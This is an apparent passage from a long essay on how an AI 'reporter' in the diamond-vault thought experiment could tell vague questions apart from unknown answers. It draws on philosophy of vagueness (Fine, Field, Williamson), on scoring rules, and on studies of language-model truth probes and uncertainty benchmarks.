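A designer could drop the tables and train the reporter to answer each compound question as a whole. This would fix the insurance case if the owner asks about the payment itself. If she asks about the two clauses separately, she gets "indeterminate" twice, and nothing in those answers shows that the payment is certain.

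### Scoring three probabilities

To train a reporter on probabilities, designers need a measure of how good each report was. One common choice is a quadratic rule. Let y, n and i be the reported probabilities of "yes", "no" and "indeterminate". Once someone has settled the outcome, Y, N and I are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other two, and

loss = (y − Y)² + (n − N)² + (i − I)²

A perfect report has a loss of 0, and the worst possible report has a loss of 2. The table shows the loss for several possible reports in case 5.

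| Reported yes / no / indeterminate | Loss if nobody touched the diamond (probability 0.4) | Loss if someone slowly replaced it (probability 0.6) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0 / 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 0.72 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The honest report in the top row has the lowest expected loss. Under the quadratic rule, any other report's expected loss is higher by the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the honest ones. Moving the 0.6 from "indeterminate" to "no", as one row does, therefore adds 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Honest probabilities always do best under this rule, but honest reporting is not always best when a single answer earns +1, 0 or −1.

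All these figures assume that someone rules the outcome "indeterminate" whenever a slow replacement has taken place. A judge can't make that ruling just by looking at the stone, as one can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window. The judge has to know what happened to the stone's atoms and then decide that the word "original" does not settle whether it is the original.

If the judge accepts only "yes" and "no", and does not count a rebuilt stone as the original, the honest report swaps expected losses with the report of 0.4 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". The honest report now has an expected loss of 1.20, and the other has 0.48. Training would then teach the reporter never to use the third value. Training could instead leave out every question that the judges cannot settle, much as Christiano and colleagues propose for their own training data. In case 5, the reporter would then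 receive a score only when nobody had touched the diamond, so its best report would be "yes" with probability 1.

Judges also disagree. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry, people differ over whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person may answer differently at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry mentions a minority of fluent speakers who draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, where others find borderline cases. Suppose that in case 4 half the judges rule "indeterminate", 30% rule "yes" and 20% rule "no". The report with the lowest expected loss is then 0.3 for "yes", 0.2 for "no" and 0.5 for "indeterminate", although the predictor is certain about every atom. These numbers forecast the judges' rulings, and an owner could easily mistake the 0.3 for a 30% chance that evidence would show the diamond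 to be the original.

Judges can also be wrong when they unanimously rule a question indeterminate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though people often ask the question as though it could have no answer. The encyclopedia also says that many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold, or cold the absence of heat, after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. Judges who made either mistake would train the reporter to output "indeterminate" for questions that have answers.

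### Where "yes" ends

The term "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, a phenomenon philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Twilight, for example, lies between day and night, but it is no easier to say when twilight begins than when night does. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, and his friend James, who has slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

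The reporter meets this problem in the slow replacement, where no particular atom marks the change from "yes" to "indeterminate". Adding a fourth value between "yes" and "indeterminate" would create two new boundaries with the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any finite number of intermediate values just delays the inevitable.

Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion, and others who agree point out that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because it is confusing, not meaningless. A designer doesn't have to take a side, but the reporter still has to output something for every number of replaced atoms.

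One solution is a fixed cut-off. Ciucci and colleagues describe a simple model in which men of 1.80 metres and over are clearly tall and those between 1.70 and 1.80 are borderline. They grant that these limits are too precise. Following the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, they suggest that the limits can be treated as artefacts of a model whose purpose is to show that there are borderline cases. For the diamond, the designer might draw the line at half the atoms. A single atom would then change the report from "yes" with certainty to "indeterminate" with certainty, though nothing the owner could care about had changed. If a judge put the line slightly higher or lower, a report on a case between the two lines would get the maximum loss of 2.

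Another solution is to let the cut-off vary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a threshold for "tall" that follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 175 cm then counts as tall with a probability of about 0.16, one of 180 cm with 0.5 and one of 185 cm with 0.84. For the diamond, a curve centred on the point where half the atoms have been replaced would make the report shift gradually from "yes" towards "indeterminate". At that point, the report would give 0.5 to "yes", 0 to "no" and 0.5 to "indeterminate".

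With a variable cut-off, a report of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 can stand for either vagueness or ignorance, because it is also the correct report when the predictor thinks it equally likely that nobody touched the diamond and that someone replaced every atom. The third value was meant to remove this ambiguity.

For this reason a fixed cut-off seems the better choice, as long as the owner knows about it. The three probabilities then reflect only uncertainty about the facts. Fine mentions treating anything that seems at all borderline as clearly borderline, which would firm up the boundary in a way that suits the vault. "Yes" would then mean "clearly yes", which is what a cautious security system needs. The drawback is that the owner would sometimes have to think about what she values in cases where most people would simply call the diamond hers.

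### A third value inside language models

Researchers have looked for a third value in the internal states of language models, where a reporter would also have to find its answers. Many earlier studies trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and labels a statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that such probes wrongly force every statement into one of two classes. They define three classes by how strongly the model's stored knowledge supports a statement:

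- true, if the probability of the statement reaches a threshold;
- false, if the probability of its negation reaches a threshold;
- neither, if both probabilities fall short.

They assembled about 22,700 simple statements, some negated, about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the roughly 6,250 "neither" statements they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned anything about Staakess in training, so these statements stood in for missing knowledge. The researchers then tested six methods on 16 openly available models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

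Asking the models directly worked poorly because they tended to overuse one label, as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct did with "false". The researchers also let three true-or-false probes abstain, labelling a statement "neither" unless exactly one of the other two labels fitted it. These probes still often labelled statements about invented cities and medicines "true" or "false" with confidence. Two probes trained on all three classes did much better. One of them, the researchers' own sAwMIL, uses every word of a statement instead of only the end, and it also transferred best between subjects.

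Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that these models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one scale. If they did, the probe's "true" and "false" directions would be opposite, and a measure of how many independent directions they span would be close to 1. For sAwMIL it was 1.93. Pushing a model's internal state along the "true" direction also shifted the probability of correct words more than that of random ones, so the model seems to use this direction when it produces text. The researchers did not run this test on the "neither" direction, so the evidence for a third signal comes from classification. The probe may be responding to unfamiliar words, because every "neither" statement contains an invented name.

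Even a perfect version of this probe would not give the vault's owner what she needs, because its "neither" means only a lack of support either way. With both thresholds at 0.9, "neither" covers case 3, where the theft and its absence each have a probability of 0.5, case 4, where even complete knowledge of the atoms supports neither answer, and case 5, where "yes" has a probability of 0.4. The class includes both ignorance and indeterminacy, and the invented statements are not borderline cases. Fine observes that a gap due to vagueness, unlike other gaps, can be closed by a decision about language. People can decide to count a rebuilt stone as the original, but no decision about the word "located" would give Staakess a location.

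The researchers say that further work should check whether their invented statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. A test relevant to the reporter would replace the invented statements with one set of real facts that the model had no chance to learn and another set of clear borderline cases, such as "A man of 175 cm is tall." If a probe could tell the two sets apart on subjects it had not seen in training, that would be some reason to think a reporter could too.

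## Separate labels for no fact and not known

A reporter can also mark indeterminacy with a label separate from its answer. The answer field gives the probability of "yes" assuming the question has an answer, and the no-fact label gives the probability that it has none. For example, a reporter could output "80% likely that the question has no answer; if it has one, 70% yes."

The owner might get this output if the predictor assigned 80% to a slow replacement of the diamond's atoms, 14% to nobody having touched it and 6% to a quick swap. The question then has a 20% chance of having an answer, and "yes" accounts for 14 of those 20 percentage points, or 70%. Multiplying gives the three probabilities of the third-value design: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for "yes", 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for "no" and 0.8 for no answer.

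The two designs contain the same numbers, but the numbers mean different things. A third truth value is an alternative answer to "yes" and "no", and the truth tables carry it into compound statements. The label is a claim about the question rather than an answer to it, like pointing out a misprint in an exam question. In case 4, the reporter can label "Is it the original?" as having no answer and still output "yes" to "Is it either the original or not?" To do this, it has to judge each compound question as a whole, as it would with a third truth value.

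| Case | No-fact label | Answer field | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Even chance of theft | 0 | 0.5 | Not known |
| 4. Slow replacement | 1.0 | blank | No fact |
| 5. 60% case 4, 40% case 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Perhaps no fact; otherwise yes |

The answer field is blank in case 4 because there is no chance that the question has an answer. In case 5 it is 1.0, which is correct, since the question has an answer only if nobody touched the diamond. But an owner who read that field alone would think the diamond was certainly untouched. The third-value design avoids this misreading because its 0.4 for "yes" already allows for the chance of no answer. A designer who uses two fields should put the label first, or hide the answer field when the label is high.

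Separating the label from the answer makes training easier. A three-probability reporter trained only on questions that people can settle would learn to output "yes" with certainty in case 5. In the two-field design, that is the right value for the answer field, so the same data can train that field. The label needs separate data from judges who rule on whether questions have answers, but their disagreements would no longer distort the answer field.

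### Is there a fact about the stone?

A simple argument seems to show that the label is always false. Field discusses it in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* and calls it "Williamson's puzzle", after the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Applied to case 4, it goes like this:

1. The stone is the original or it is not.
2. If it is the original, then it is a fact that it is. If it is not, then it is a fact that it is not.
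3. So there is a fact about whether the stone is the original.

In *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy*, Barnett (2003) argues that supposing a question has no settled answer leads to a contradiction. Suppose it is unsettled whether Jud is bald. Then it is not true that he is bald, and not true that he is not bald. But he is bald only if it is true that he is, so he is not bald. By the same reasoning, it is also not the case that he is not bald. The same steps work for any question. Many philosophers look for a mistake in such arguments, but Barnett prefers to accept that every question has an answer and explain why some merely seem to lack one.

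In 2000, Field explored keeping the first step and rejecting the second. On this option, "it is a determinate fact that the stone is the original" is a stronger claim than "the stone is the original", and it fails in case 4. He then had to explain what "determinate" adds. Precisifications do not help much, because a precisification of a word must include everything the word determinately applies to, which makes the explanation circular. He also had to explain why it is misguided to wonder whether the stone is the original if it either is or is not. He proposed the model in which a person withholds credence from both answers. In *No fact of the matter* he instead gave up excluded middle, and with it the first step.

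Field rejects the first step without denying it, by accepting neither the statement nor its negation. Denying it would lead back to Barnett's contradiction, because anyone who says "it is not the case that the stone is the original or not" can infer, by ordinary rules, that it is not the original and also that it is not "not the original". In *Why You Don't Need Brain Surgery to Change Logic*, an interview with Marshall, Field explained that his approach lets him accept that a man with no hairs is bald and that a man with a million is not, while rejecting the claim that a single hair marks the boundary. For the vault, he could reject the claim that one particular atom ended the original diamond. He also advised against calling a borderline claim "neither true nor false", which is how most people would read a third truth value.

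If the reporter only withheld both answers, however, the owner would not learn that the question has no determinate answer. Field makes this point about people. Someone who won't accept "Joe is rich or he is not" shows only that she doesn't know the matter to be determinate. She needs another expression to say that it is indeterminate, and the "no fact" label gives the reporter one.

Giving up the law of excluded middle has drawbacks. We would have to choose among the many rival logics that lack it, and we would have to stop relying on the law wherever a word might be vague, which could be nearly everywhere. In the interview, Field conceded that the case for changing logic is weaker for vagueness than for paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". He also granted that the view that one hair makes the difference between bald and not bald is not obviously untenable.

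Williamson thinks that one hair does make the difference. He keeps classical logic, including the principle that every statement is either true or false. *Williamson on Epistemicism* (Dorr 2005) sets out the argument that "TW is thin" is true or false, and we know neither that TW is thin nor that he is not, so there is something we do not know. On this view, the stone in case 4 either is or is not the original, and nobody can find out which.

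Soames (2017), in *Rejecting Excluded Middle*, argues that the rules for words like "young" and "red" come from how people ordinarily use them, and asks how that use could create boundaries that speakers cannot perceive or discover.

Field objects that epistemicism blurs a distinction that science depends on. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events happen at the same absolute time, but they disagreed about whether there was any fact to verify, and nearly everyone has regarded this as a real disagreement. Some epistemicists reply that physics prevents us from learning certain details about a black hole, whereas in borderline cases the concepts themselves make knowledge impossible. Field answers that epistemicists can't say this, because if there is a determinate fact about whether a man with Joe's finances is rich, our failure to detect it can only be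 "a medical limitation on our part".

A person can also decline to answer without being ignorant of anything. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr imagines someone who can see a glass that is about two-thirds full. Another person, who can't see it, asks whether it is "pretty full". The first person is honest and wants to help, but she has good reason to avoid both "yes" and "no", because either would make the questioner less confident of the truth, which is that the glass is between 60% and 70% full. The reporter in case 4 is in a similar position. Either answer would mislead the owner about the atoms, while the label would at least lead her to suspect something between an untouched stone and a plain fake.

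### What the label means to an epistemicist

An epistemicist thinks every question of this kind has an answer, so for her the label, read literally, is always false. She could still find it useful, because Williamson's account separates case 3 from case 4 in its own way. Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* explains what makes ignorance in borderline cases special.

Williamson holds that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose someone correctly calls Jack bald. The speaker might easily have been wrong because Jack might have had more hair, or because people might have used "bald" slightly differently, so that the same sentence about the same scalp was false. Native speakers would not notice so small a change in meaning. In borderline cases, this possible difference in meaning is what prevents knowledge.

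The owner in case 3 doesn't know the answer because, for all she knows, the world could be either of two ways. In case 4 she could know the history of every atom and still not know the answer, because a tiny shift in the use of "original" might have changed the correct answer without her noticing. An epistemicist can therefore read the label as "the obstacle is the meaning of the words, not a missing fact about the stone". This wording is better than "no evidence could settle this", which would also cover ordinary facts that have left no trace, such as whether a visitor in 1950 touched the diamond with his left hand.

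The two readings differ on what happens when the owner settles the question. Suppose her insurance policy covers "the loss of the original diamond", and she and the insurer agree that a rebuilt stone does not count as the original. On Field's view, they have filled a gap in the policy. For an epistemicist, the policy already had a correct interpretation, and they may have picked the wrong one, though nobody could ever show that they had. Either way, the practical advice is to stop testing the stone and come to an agreement.

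The label's wording matters more than the philosophy behind it. Williamson notes that a detective who asks "Who was definitely in the building last night?" probably wants to know who is known to have been there. An owner told there is "no definite answer" could likewise think the answer is merely unknown and go looking for witnesses. "The meaning of 'original' does not settle this" is less likely to be misread that way.

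Another of Williamson's examples supports attaching the label to the question as worded. "Furze" and "gorse" are two names for the same shrub, and a speaker can understand either without knowing the other. It is vague when the first such plants evolved. It is definite that all furze is furze, but it does not seem definite that all furze is gorse, because people could easily have applied one word slightly more broadly than the other. If so, two sentences with the same meaning can differ in whether they are definitely true, and one response Williamson considers is that "definitely" is partly about the sentence itself. A reporter should therefore be ready to change its label when the owner rephrases her question. For example, "Does the stone contain the same atoms as before?" has a clear answer in case 4.

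### One label or several

Questions can lack an answer for different reasons, which call for different responses. A single catch-all label would give the owner the same output in all three situations.

| Reason | The owner's question | What the predictor has worked out | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague boundary | "Is the original diamond still in the vault?" | Someone slowly replaced its atoms. | Decide what counts as the original |
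| False presupposition | "Did the thief come before midnight?" | There was no thief. | Drop the question |
| Unspecified detail | "Is the camera working?" | There are two cameras, and one is broken. | Name the camera |

The owner could not resolve the question about the thief who never existed by deciding what she cares about. Philosophers disagree about whether a statement with a false presupposition is false or has no truth value, but this matters less to her than whether the answer misleads her. If the reporter outputs only "no", she may conclude that the thief came after midnight.

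Labels that give a reason also rely on fewer philosophical assumptions than the catch-all. Barnett denies that any question is truly indeterminate, but he accepts that several real phenomena make people think otherwise. He examines incomplete definitions, hidden relativity, vagueness, comparatives and statements about what would have happened. Someone who agrees with him would reject "there is no fact of the matter" but could still accept "nobody ever defined 'original' for a stone rebuilt atom by atom".

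A list of reasons will always have gaps, though. Field mentions two questions that don't fit neatly into the table above: whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better, and whether Bizet and Verdi would have been French had they been compatriots. The categories also overlap. If the owner in case 4 asks "Did the thief who took the original come before midnight?", her question presupposes that the original was stolen, which is itself a borderline matter. More labels also give judges more to disagree about, since they have to agree on whether a question lacks an answer and also on why.

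Williams (2008) asks why a bluish-green chair might be neither definitely blue nor definitely not blue. He considers a vague word, an unknown fact, and some philosophers' view that the world itself can be unsettled, however people describe it. If the future is open, a label for an unsettled world would bring back the trouble with forecasts, so it seems better to restrict the label to cases where the question itself fails and to leave forecasts to the answer field.

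As a reasonable compromise, the reporter could give one probability that the question has no answer, and a reason from a short list that includes "other". Judges would then mainly need to agree on the probability. Getting the reason wrong is usually less serious than confusing "no fact" with "not known", because the owner still knows that something is wrong with her question.

### Testing the two labels on language models

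Language models already struggle to choose between labels of this kind. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced UA-Bench, a benchmark of over 3,500 questions. A model can respond to each question with an answer, with "Data Uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information, or with "Model Uncertain" if the question has a single answer that the model can't reliably find. The models had no search engine or other tools.

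The answerable questions are hard, including olympiad mathematics and trivia that normally takes several web searches. The unanswerable ones include school mathematics problems with a missing condition and everyday questions from an earlier collection called SelfAware. The label "Model Uncertain" counts as correct whenever a model fails to solve an answerable question, so it depends on what each model can do, and nobody assigned it to any question in advance.

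Each label has a score from 0 to 100, the F1 score, which combines how often a model uses the label where it belongs with how rarely it uses it elsewhere. For "Data Uncertain", the definition reduces to

score = 100 × 2R / (1 + R + W)

where R is the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels "Data Uncertain" and W is the share of its failures on answerable questions that it labels the same way. The score for "Model Uncertain" works the same way with the two groups exchanged. A model that output "Data Uncertain" every time would have R = 1 and W = 1, and would score 66.7.

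Ren and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the results for some of the larger ones, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: Data Uncertain | Knowledge: Model Uncertain | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: Data Uncertain | Reasoning: Model Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
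| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, Thinking | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognise flawed questions reasonably well but are bad at recognising their own limits. The first claim seems generous, because on the knowledge questions no model scored more than 12 points above the 66.7 it would get by always blaming the question. The second is well supported. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the 18 models on both kinds of task, scored only 29.0 for "Model Uncertain" on the knowledge questions.

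On reasoning tasks, Qwen3-235B's "Model Uncertain" score was 84.8 without thinking mode and 0.0 with it, when the model reasoned at length before answering. The two scores come from separately released variants of the model, which may differ in more than the length of their reasoning. In all five Qwen3 pairs in the study, the thinking variant scored lower on the reasoning tasks, but in three of the five it scored higher on the knowledge tasks. The highest score on the reasoning tasks, 89.5, came from GPT-5 mini, which is also a thinking model.

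Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning strengthens models' expectation that every problem has a solution, so when they fail, they attribute the failure to the question instead of their own limits. The outputs they read included errors of this kind. One question was about a joke that someone removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable.

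The scores alone can't show that this explains the collapse. A score of 0.0 means the model never used "Model Uncertain" correctly on the problems it failed. It could have labelled them "Data Uncertain" or given wrong answers. Its "Data Uncertain" score of 68.1 fits either account. The model would get that score if it recognised every unanswerable question but also applied the label to about 94% of the problems it failed, or if it never applied the label to an answerable question but recognised only about 52% of the unanswerable ones. If anything, a model that treats every problem as solvable seems more likely to guess.

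It matters just as much for the vault whether "Data Uncertain" means that a question has no answer, and often it doesn't. In one of the mathematics problems, Marissa makes three-quarters as many pounds of chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and the task is to find how much they make together in a 12-hour day. Nobody can work this out without knowing how much one of them makes. But if Marissa and Ruiz were real, their chocolates would have a definite weight that someone could measure. Another "Data Uncertain" question is what people who are born deaf hear when they think. The answer may vary from person to person, but researchers could at least ask them.

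The SelfAware questions may include more of these. Ren and colleagues cite SelfAware and two other collections together as sorting unanswerable questions into types that include unknown answers, false premises and subjective questions. They use a manually checked part of SelfAware that spans several categories, and they count all of it as "Data Uncertain". If that part contains questions with unknown answers, a model that correctly outputs "Model Uncertain" for them would be marked wrong, because the models are told to use that label only for questions with a single correct answer in principle. One such question would be whether there is life on other planets, which Dorr uses as an example of real ignorance.

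Ren and colleagues also trained two small models to use the labels better. They took mathematics problems with known answers and had another model rewrite some to omit a condition and others to be extremely difficult. The 5,000 training problems included 554 with missing information and 1,594 very hard ones. A model scored +1 for a correct answer or the correct label, 0 for "Model Uncertain" when that label was wrong, and −1 for anything else.

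On reasoning tasks, this raised the "Model Uncertain" score of Qwen3-4B from 23.3 to 53.5, and that of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode from 18.7 to 60.8. Accuracy did not fall. Although the training data contained only mathematics, scores on knowledge questions also rose, from 7.6 to 20.7 for the 4B model and from 35.6 to 54.1 for the 8B model. Despite these large gains, both models are still far from reliable.

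In a comparison run, training Qwen3-4B only on answerable problems lowered its "Data Uncertain" score on reasoning tasks from 68.6 to 21.4. The vault's reporter could lose its no-fact label in the same way if it were trained only on questions with clear answers, which is another reason to give the label training data of its own. Choosing what to reward in that data is difficult, because the wrong reward can encourage the wrong label.

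Ren and colleagues treat the two kinds of uncertainty as mutually exclusive and leave out questions that involve both. UA-Bench therefore has no counterpart to case 5, where the owner needs a probability in each field.

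## Answers for each way of making the question precise

The owner learns from a no-fact label that the word "original" does not settle her question, but she does not learn which meanings she could choose between. A reporter could show her those meanings by answering the question once for each way of making it precise. In case 4, the slow replacement, it could output, "If you mean the same matter, no. If you mean the same continuous object, yes."

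The idea comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that Fine set out in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*.

### True on every precisification

Fine thinks of a vague word as one whose meaning has gaps. A complete precisification fills all the gaps at once, so every sentence becomes plainly true or plainly false and ordinary logic applies. He then defines truth for the vague language by looking at all the admissible precisifications together:

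- a statement is determinately true if it is true on every one of them;
- it is determinately false if it is false on every one of them;
- it is indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

Fine calls this a principle of non-pedantry, on which "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

In case 4, the theory makes "it is the original or it is not" true. If "original" means the same matter, the stone is not the original, so the second half is true. If it means the same continuous object, the stone is the original, so the first half is true. The whole statement is true either way, although neither half is determinately true.

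That sounds odd, because an "or" statement is usually true because one particular half is true. Fine makes it easier to accept with an ambiguous sentence, "John went to the bank". John went to fish, not to get money, so the sentence is true if "bank" means a river bank and false if it means a money bank. But "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings, as long as "bank" keeps the same meaning throughout.

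The theory also handles compound questions that three-valued truth tables can't, such as the one about the thief's second stone. The "same matter" reading makes the stone in his workshop the original, and the "same continuous object" reading makes the one in the vault the original. So "both stones are the original" is false on each reading, and "at least one of them is the original" is true on each.

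The theory is harder to accept when the owner asks whether there was one atom whose replacement ended the original diamond. Every complete precisification draws a sharp line, so on each of them there was such an atom, and the answer is "yes". But they draw the line at different atoms, so there is no atom that the reporter could name as the one. Fine accepts the parallel result for baldness, where some number of hairs marks the boundary on every precisification but the number varies. An owner who heard only "yes" would think that the reporter had found the atom. The reporter could avoid misleading her by listing the answers separately, for example one atom if the stone must keep half of its matter and a much earlier one if it must keep 90%.

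Fine later became dissatisfied with supervaluationism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument he gave in 2020 against the possibility of borderline cases. The reporter's output format does not depend on the outcome of that debate. It requires only that "original" has more than one reasonable exact meaning, and that the answer can depend on which one is used.

### The procedure and the five cases

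A reporter could apply the theory in three steps:

1. List the admissible precisifications of the question.
2. Give the probability of "yes" under each one, using whatever the predictor has worked out.
3. Compare the answers.

The list for the vault might have two entries. Under "same matter", the stone is the original if it contains at least half of the atoms that were in the stone the owner bought. Under "same continuous object", it is the original if it developed from the stone she bought through gradual changes, without one stone ever replacing another.

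| Case | Same matter | Same continuous object | What the owner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Untouched | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2. Quick swap | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3. Even chance of theft | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not known |
| 4. Slow replacement | 0 | 1.0 | It depends on the meaning |
| 5. 60% case 4, 40% case 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Yes on one meaning, not known on the other |

Ignorance appears as a middling number within a column, and indeterminacy as a difference between columns. Case 5 has both.

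Comparing the finished columns can still mislead. Suppose the predictor gives a 50% probability to a slow replacement and 50% to a thief having taken the diamond apart and later rebuilt it from its own atoms. Slow replacement preserves the continuous object but not the matter, while rebuilding preserves the matter but arguably not the continuous object. Both columns therefore show 0.5, exactly as in case 3, although the question has no determinate answer in either history.

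The remedy is to compare the answers within each possible history and only then add up the probabilities. The reporter can then output one more number, the probability that the precisifications disagree. It is 0 in case 3 and 1 in the example with the rebuilt diamond. If the two columns show a and b, this probability can lie anywhere between the following limits:

lowest: the difference between a and b

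highest: the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b

In case 5 both limits are 0.6, so the columns are enough on their own. In case 3 the limits are 0 and 1, so the columns don't show whether the precisifications disagree. With the extra number, the owner has the same three probabilities as in the other designs and can also see which meanings lead to different answers.

### What belongs on the list

Fine leaves "admissible" undefined, but his account constrains it. A precisification extends a word's meaning without changing it, so whatever was clearly true or clearly false must stay that way. It must also preserve the connections between cases. If Herbert counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs, and if a stone with half its original atoms counts as the same stone, so does one with two-thirds.

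To apply the requirement about clear cases, a designer can test each proposed entry on cases that everybody agrees about. "Every atom is still in place" fails, because a diamond that loses an atom during cleaning is clearly the same diamond. "A stone of the same size, cut and sparkle" fails too, because a thief's perfect fake would count as the original.

Without such a test, a bad list can hide a real disagreement or create a false one. The table gives the probability of "yes" under each entry.

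| List | Case 2: quick swap | Case 4: slow replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Same matter; same continuous object | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1.0 |
| At least half the same atoms; at least 90% of the same atoms | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Same matter; same size, cut and sparkle | 0 and 1.0 | 0 and 1.0 |

With the list of atom counts alone, the slow replacement looks like a plain theft. With the list that includes size, cut and sparkle, the numbers for case 4 happen to be right, but a plain theft looks like a question about words.

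The test cannot explain what makes a case clear, because people have to agree on the clear cases before they can use it. Fine also allows that "admissible" may itself be vague. For example, some people would accept a rule that the stone must keep 95% of its atoms, and others would find it absurdly strict. Whether a question counts as indeterminate will sometimes depend on whether such a rule is admissible.

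The list may also be empty. "Miasma", the bad air that people once blamed for flu, may be a concept that nobody can make exact without giving up something central to it. Fine rightly requires at least one precisification, because with an empty list "yes on every entry" and "no on every entry" are both trivially true, and a program that checks only whether all the entries agree could output either answer. If the list is empty, the reporter should fall back on a no-fact label.

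### How many entries are enough

If two admissible ways of making a question precise give different answers, the question is indeterminate, however many other ways there are. Even if all the ways on a list give the same answer, the question may still be indeterminate, because an admissible way missing from the list might give a different one.

Two entries can cover every way of making a vague word precise if the strictest and loosest admissible limits give the same answer, because every limit between them then gives that answer too. Otherwise the list would seem to need infinitely many entries, since the number of atoms that a stone must keep, for example, could be set almost anywhere.

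Many words are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even if we settle on emotional harm, in some cases it will be unclear whether the word applies. "Same matter" is vague in the same way. Suppose the thief stopped when 40% of the first atoms were left. The stone would be the original if "same matter" required a third of those atoms, but not if it required half.

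The list grows quickly if the reporter includes both ends of every range. A question with five independent choices, each with two options, has 32 complete precisifications, which is too many for most readers. But the reporter can merge entries that give the same answers in every history the predictor considers possible. In case 4 hardly any of the first atoms remain, so every reasonable limit on atoms gives "no", and one column can represent all those limits.

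### Whether to weight the entries

A designer might give each precisification a weight and report the average. In case 5, equal weights give 0.7, the same figure as the middling view, and the owner can no longer see what produced it. Williams objects that such weights treat indeterminacy as a further layer of uncertainty. Averaging requires assigning each precisification a probability of being the right one.

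That probability makes sense when the asker had one meaning in mind. A friend who asks whether John went to the bank means one kind of bank, and a listener can estimate how likely each kind is. The owner in case 4 may never have had either meaning in mind, in which case a weight of 0.5 on "same matter" would not be the probability of anything.

Refusing to use weights has a drawback, though. Suppose a court has seized both the stone from the vault and the stone from the thief's workshop, and will release each for a fee of $1,000. The original is worth $10,000 to the owner, and any other stone is worth nothing. If she takes both, she gains $8,000 on either meaning. If she takes only one, she gains $9,000 or loses $1,000, depending on the meaning. Taking both looks prudent, and with equal weights it is clearly best, since taking only one has an expected gain of $4,000. But on each meaning,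 she would do better to take only the stone that counts as the original, so Williams would have to rule out taking both.

He could reply that the owner can choose a meaning and then pay for one stone. That is a good answer if the choice is really hers. But if a judge will later rule on which stone is the original, the ruling is uncertain, and the weights can be the probabilities of each possible ruling. So a reporter should leave its columns unweighted by default, and add weights only when it can name the uncertain fact they give probabilities for.

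### Distinctions that people cannot state

Fine allows for precisifications, or exact versions of a vague word, that nobody can put into words. He thinks people can grasp these versions as a whole without being able to pick out any of them, just as a person can understand what a precise shade of red is without being able to specify one. So a reporter could be right that some ways of making "original" exact include the stone and others exclude it, even if no human language had words for the difference.

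This could happen if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. If it describes the world as changing physical fields, like the AI in Christiano and colleagues' chair example, "the same atoms" may not correspond to anything definite in its model of the stone. "Same matter" would then need to be made precise too, perhaps in a way the owner could not follow.

The reporter could describe such entries by their consequences, such as whether a laboratory would match the stone to its old certificate, or whether anyone ever interrupted its history. The owner can choose between consequences even if she does not understand the physics. But two ways of making the question precise that have the same consequences would share one description, so the reporter would have to give one number for both. If the stone is the original under one of them but not the other, a 0.5 in that column would look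 like ignorance. Each column therefore needs its own probability that the entry still does not settle the question. If that probability is high in every column, the owner is no better off than with a no-fact label.

### Question answering by interpretation

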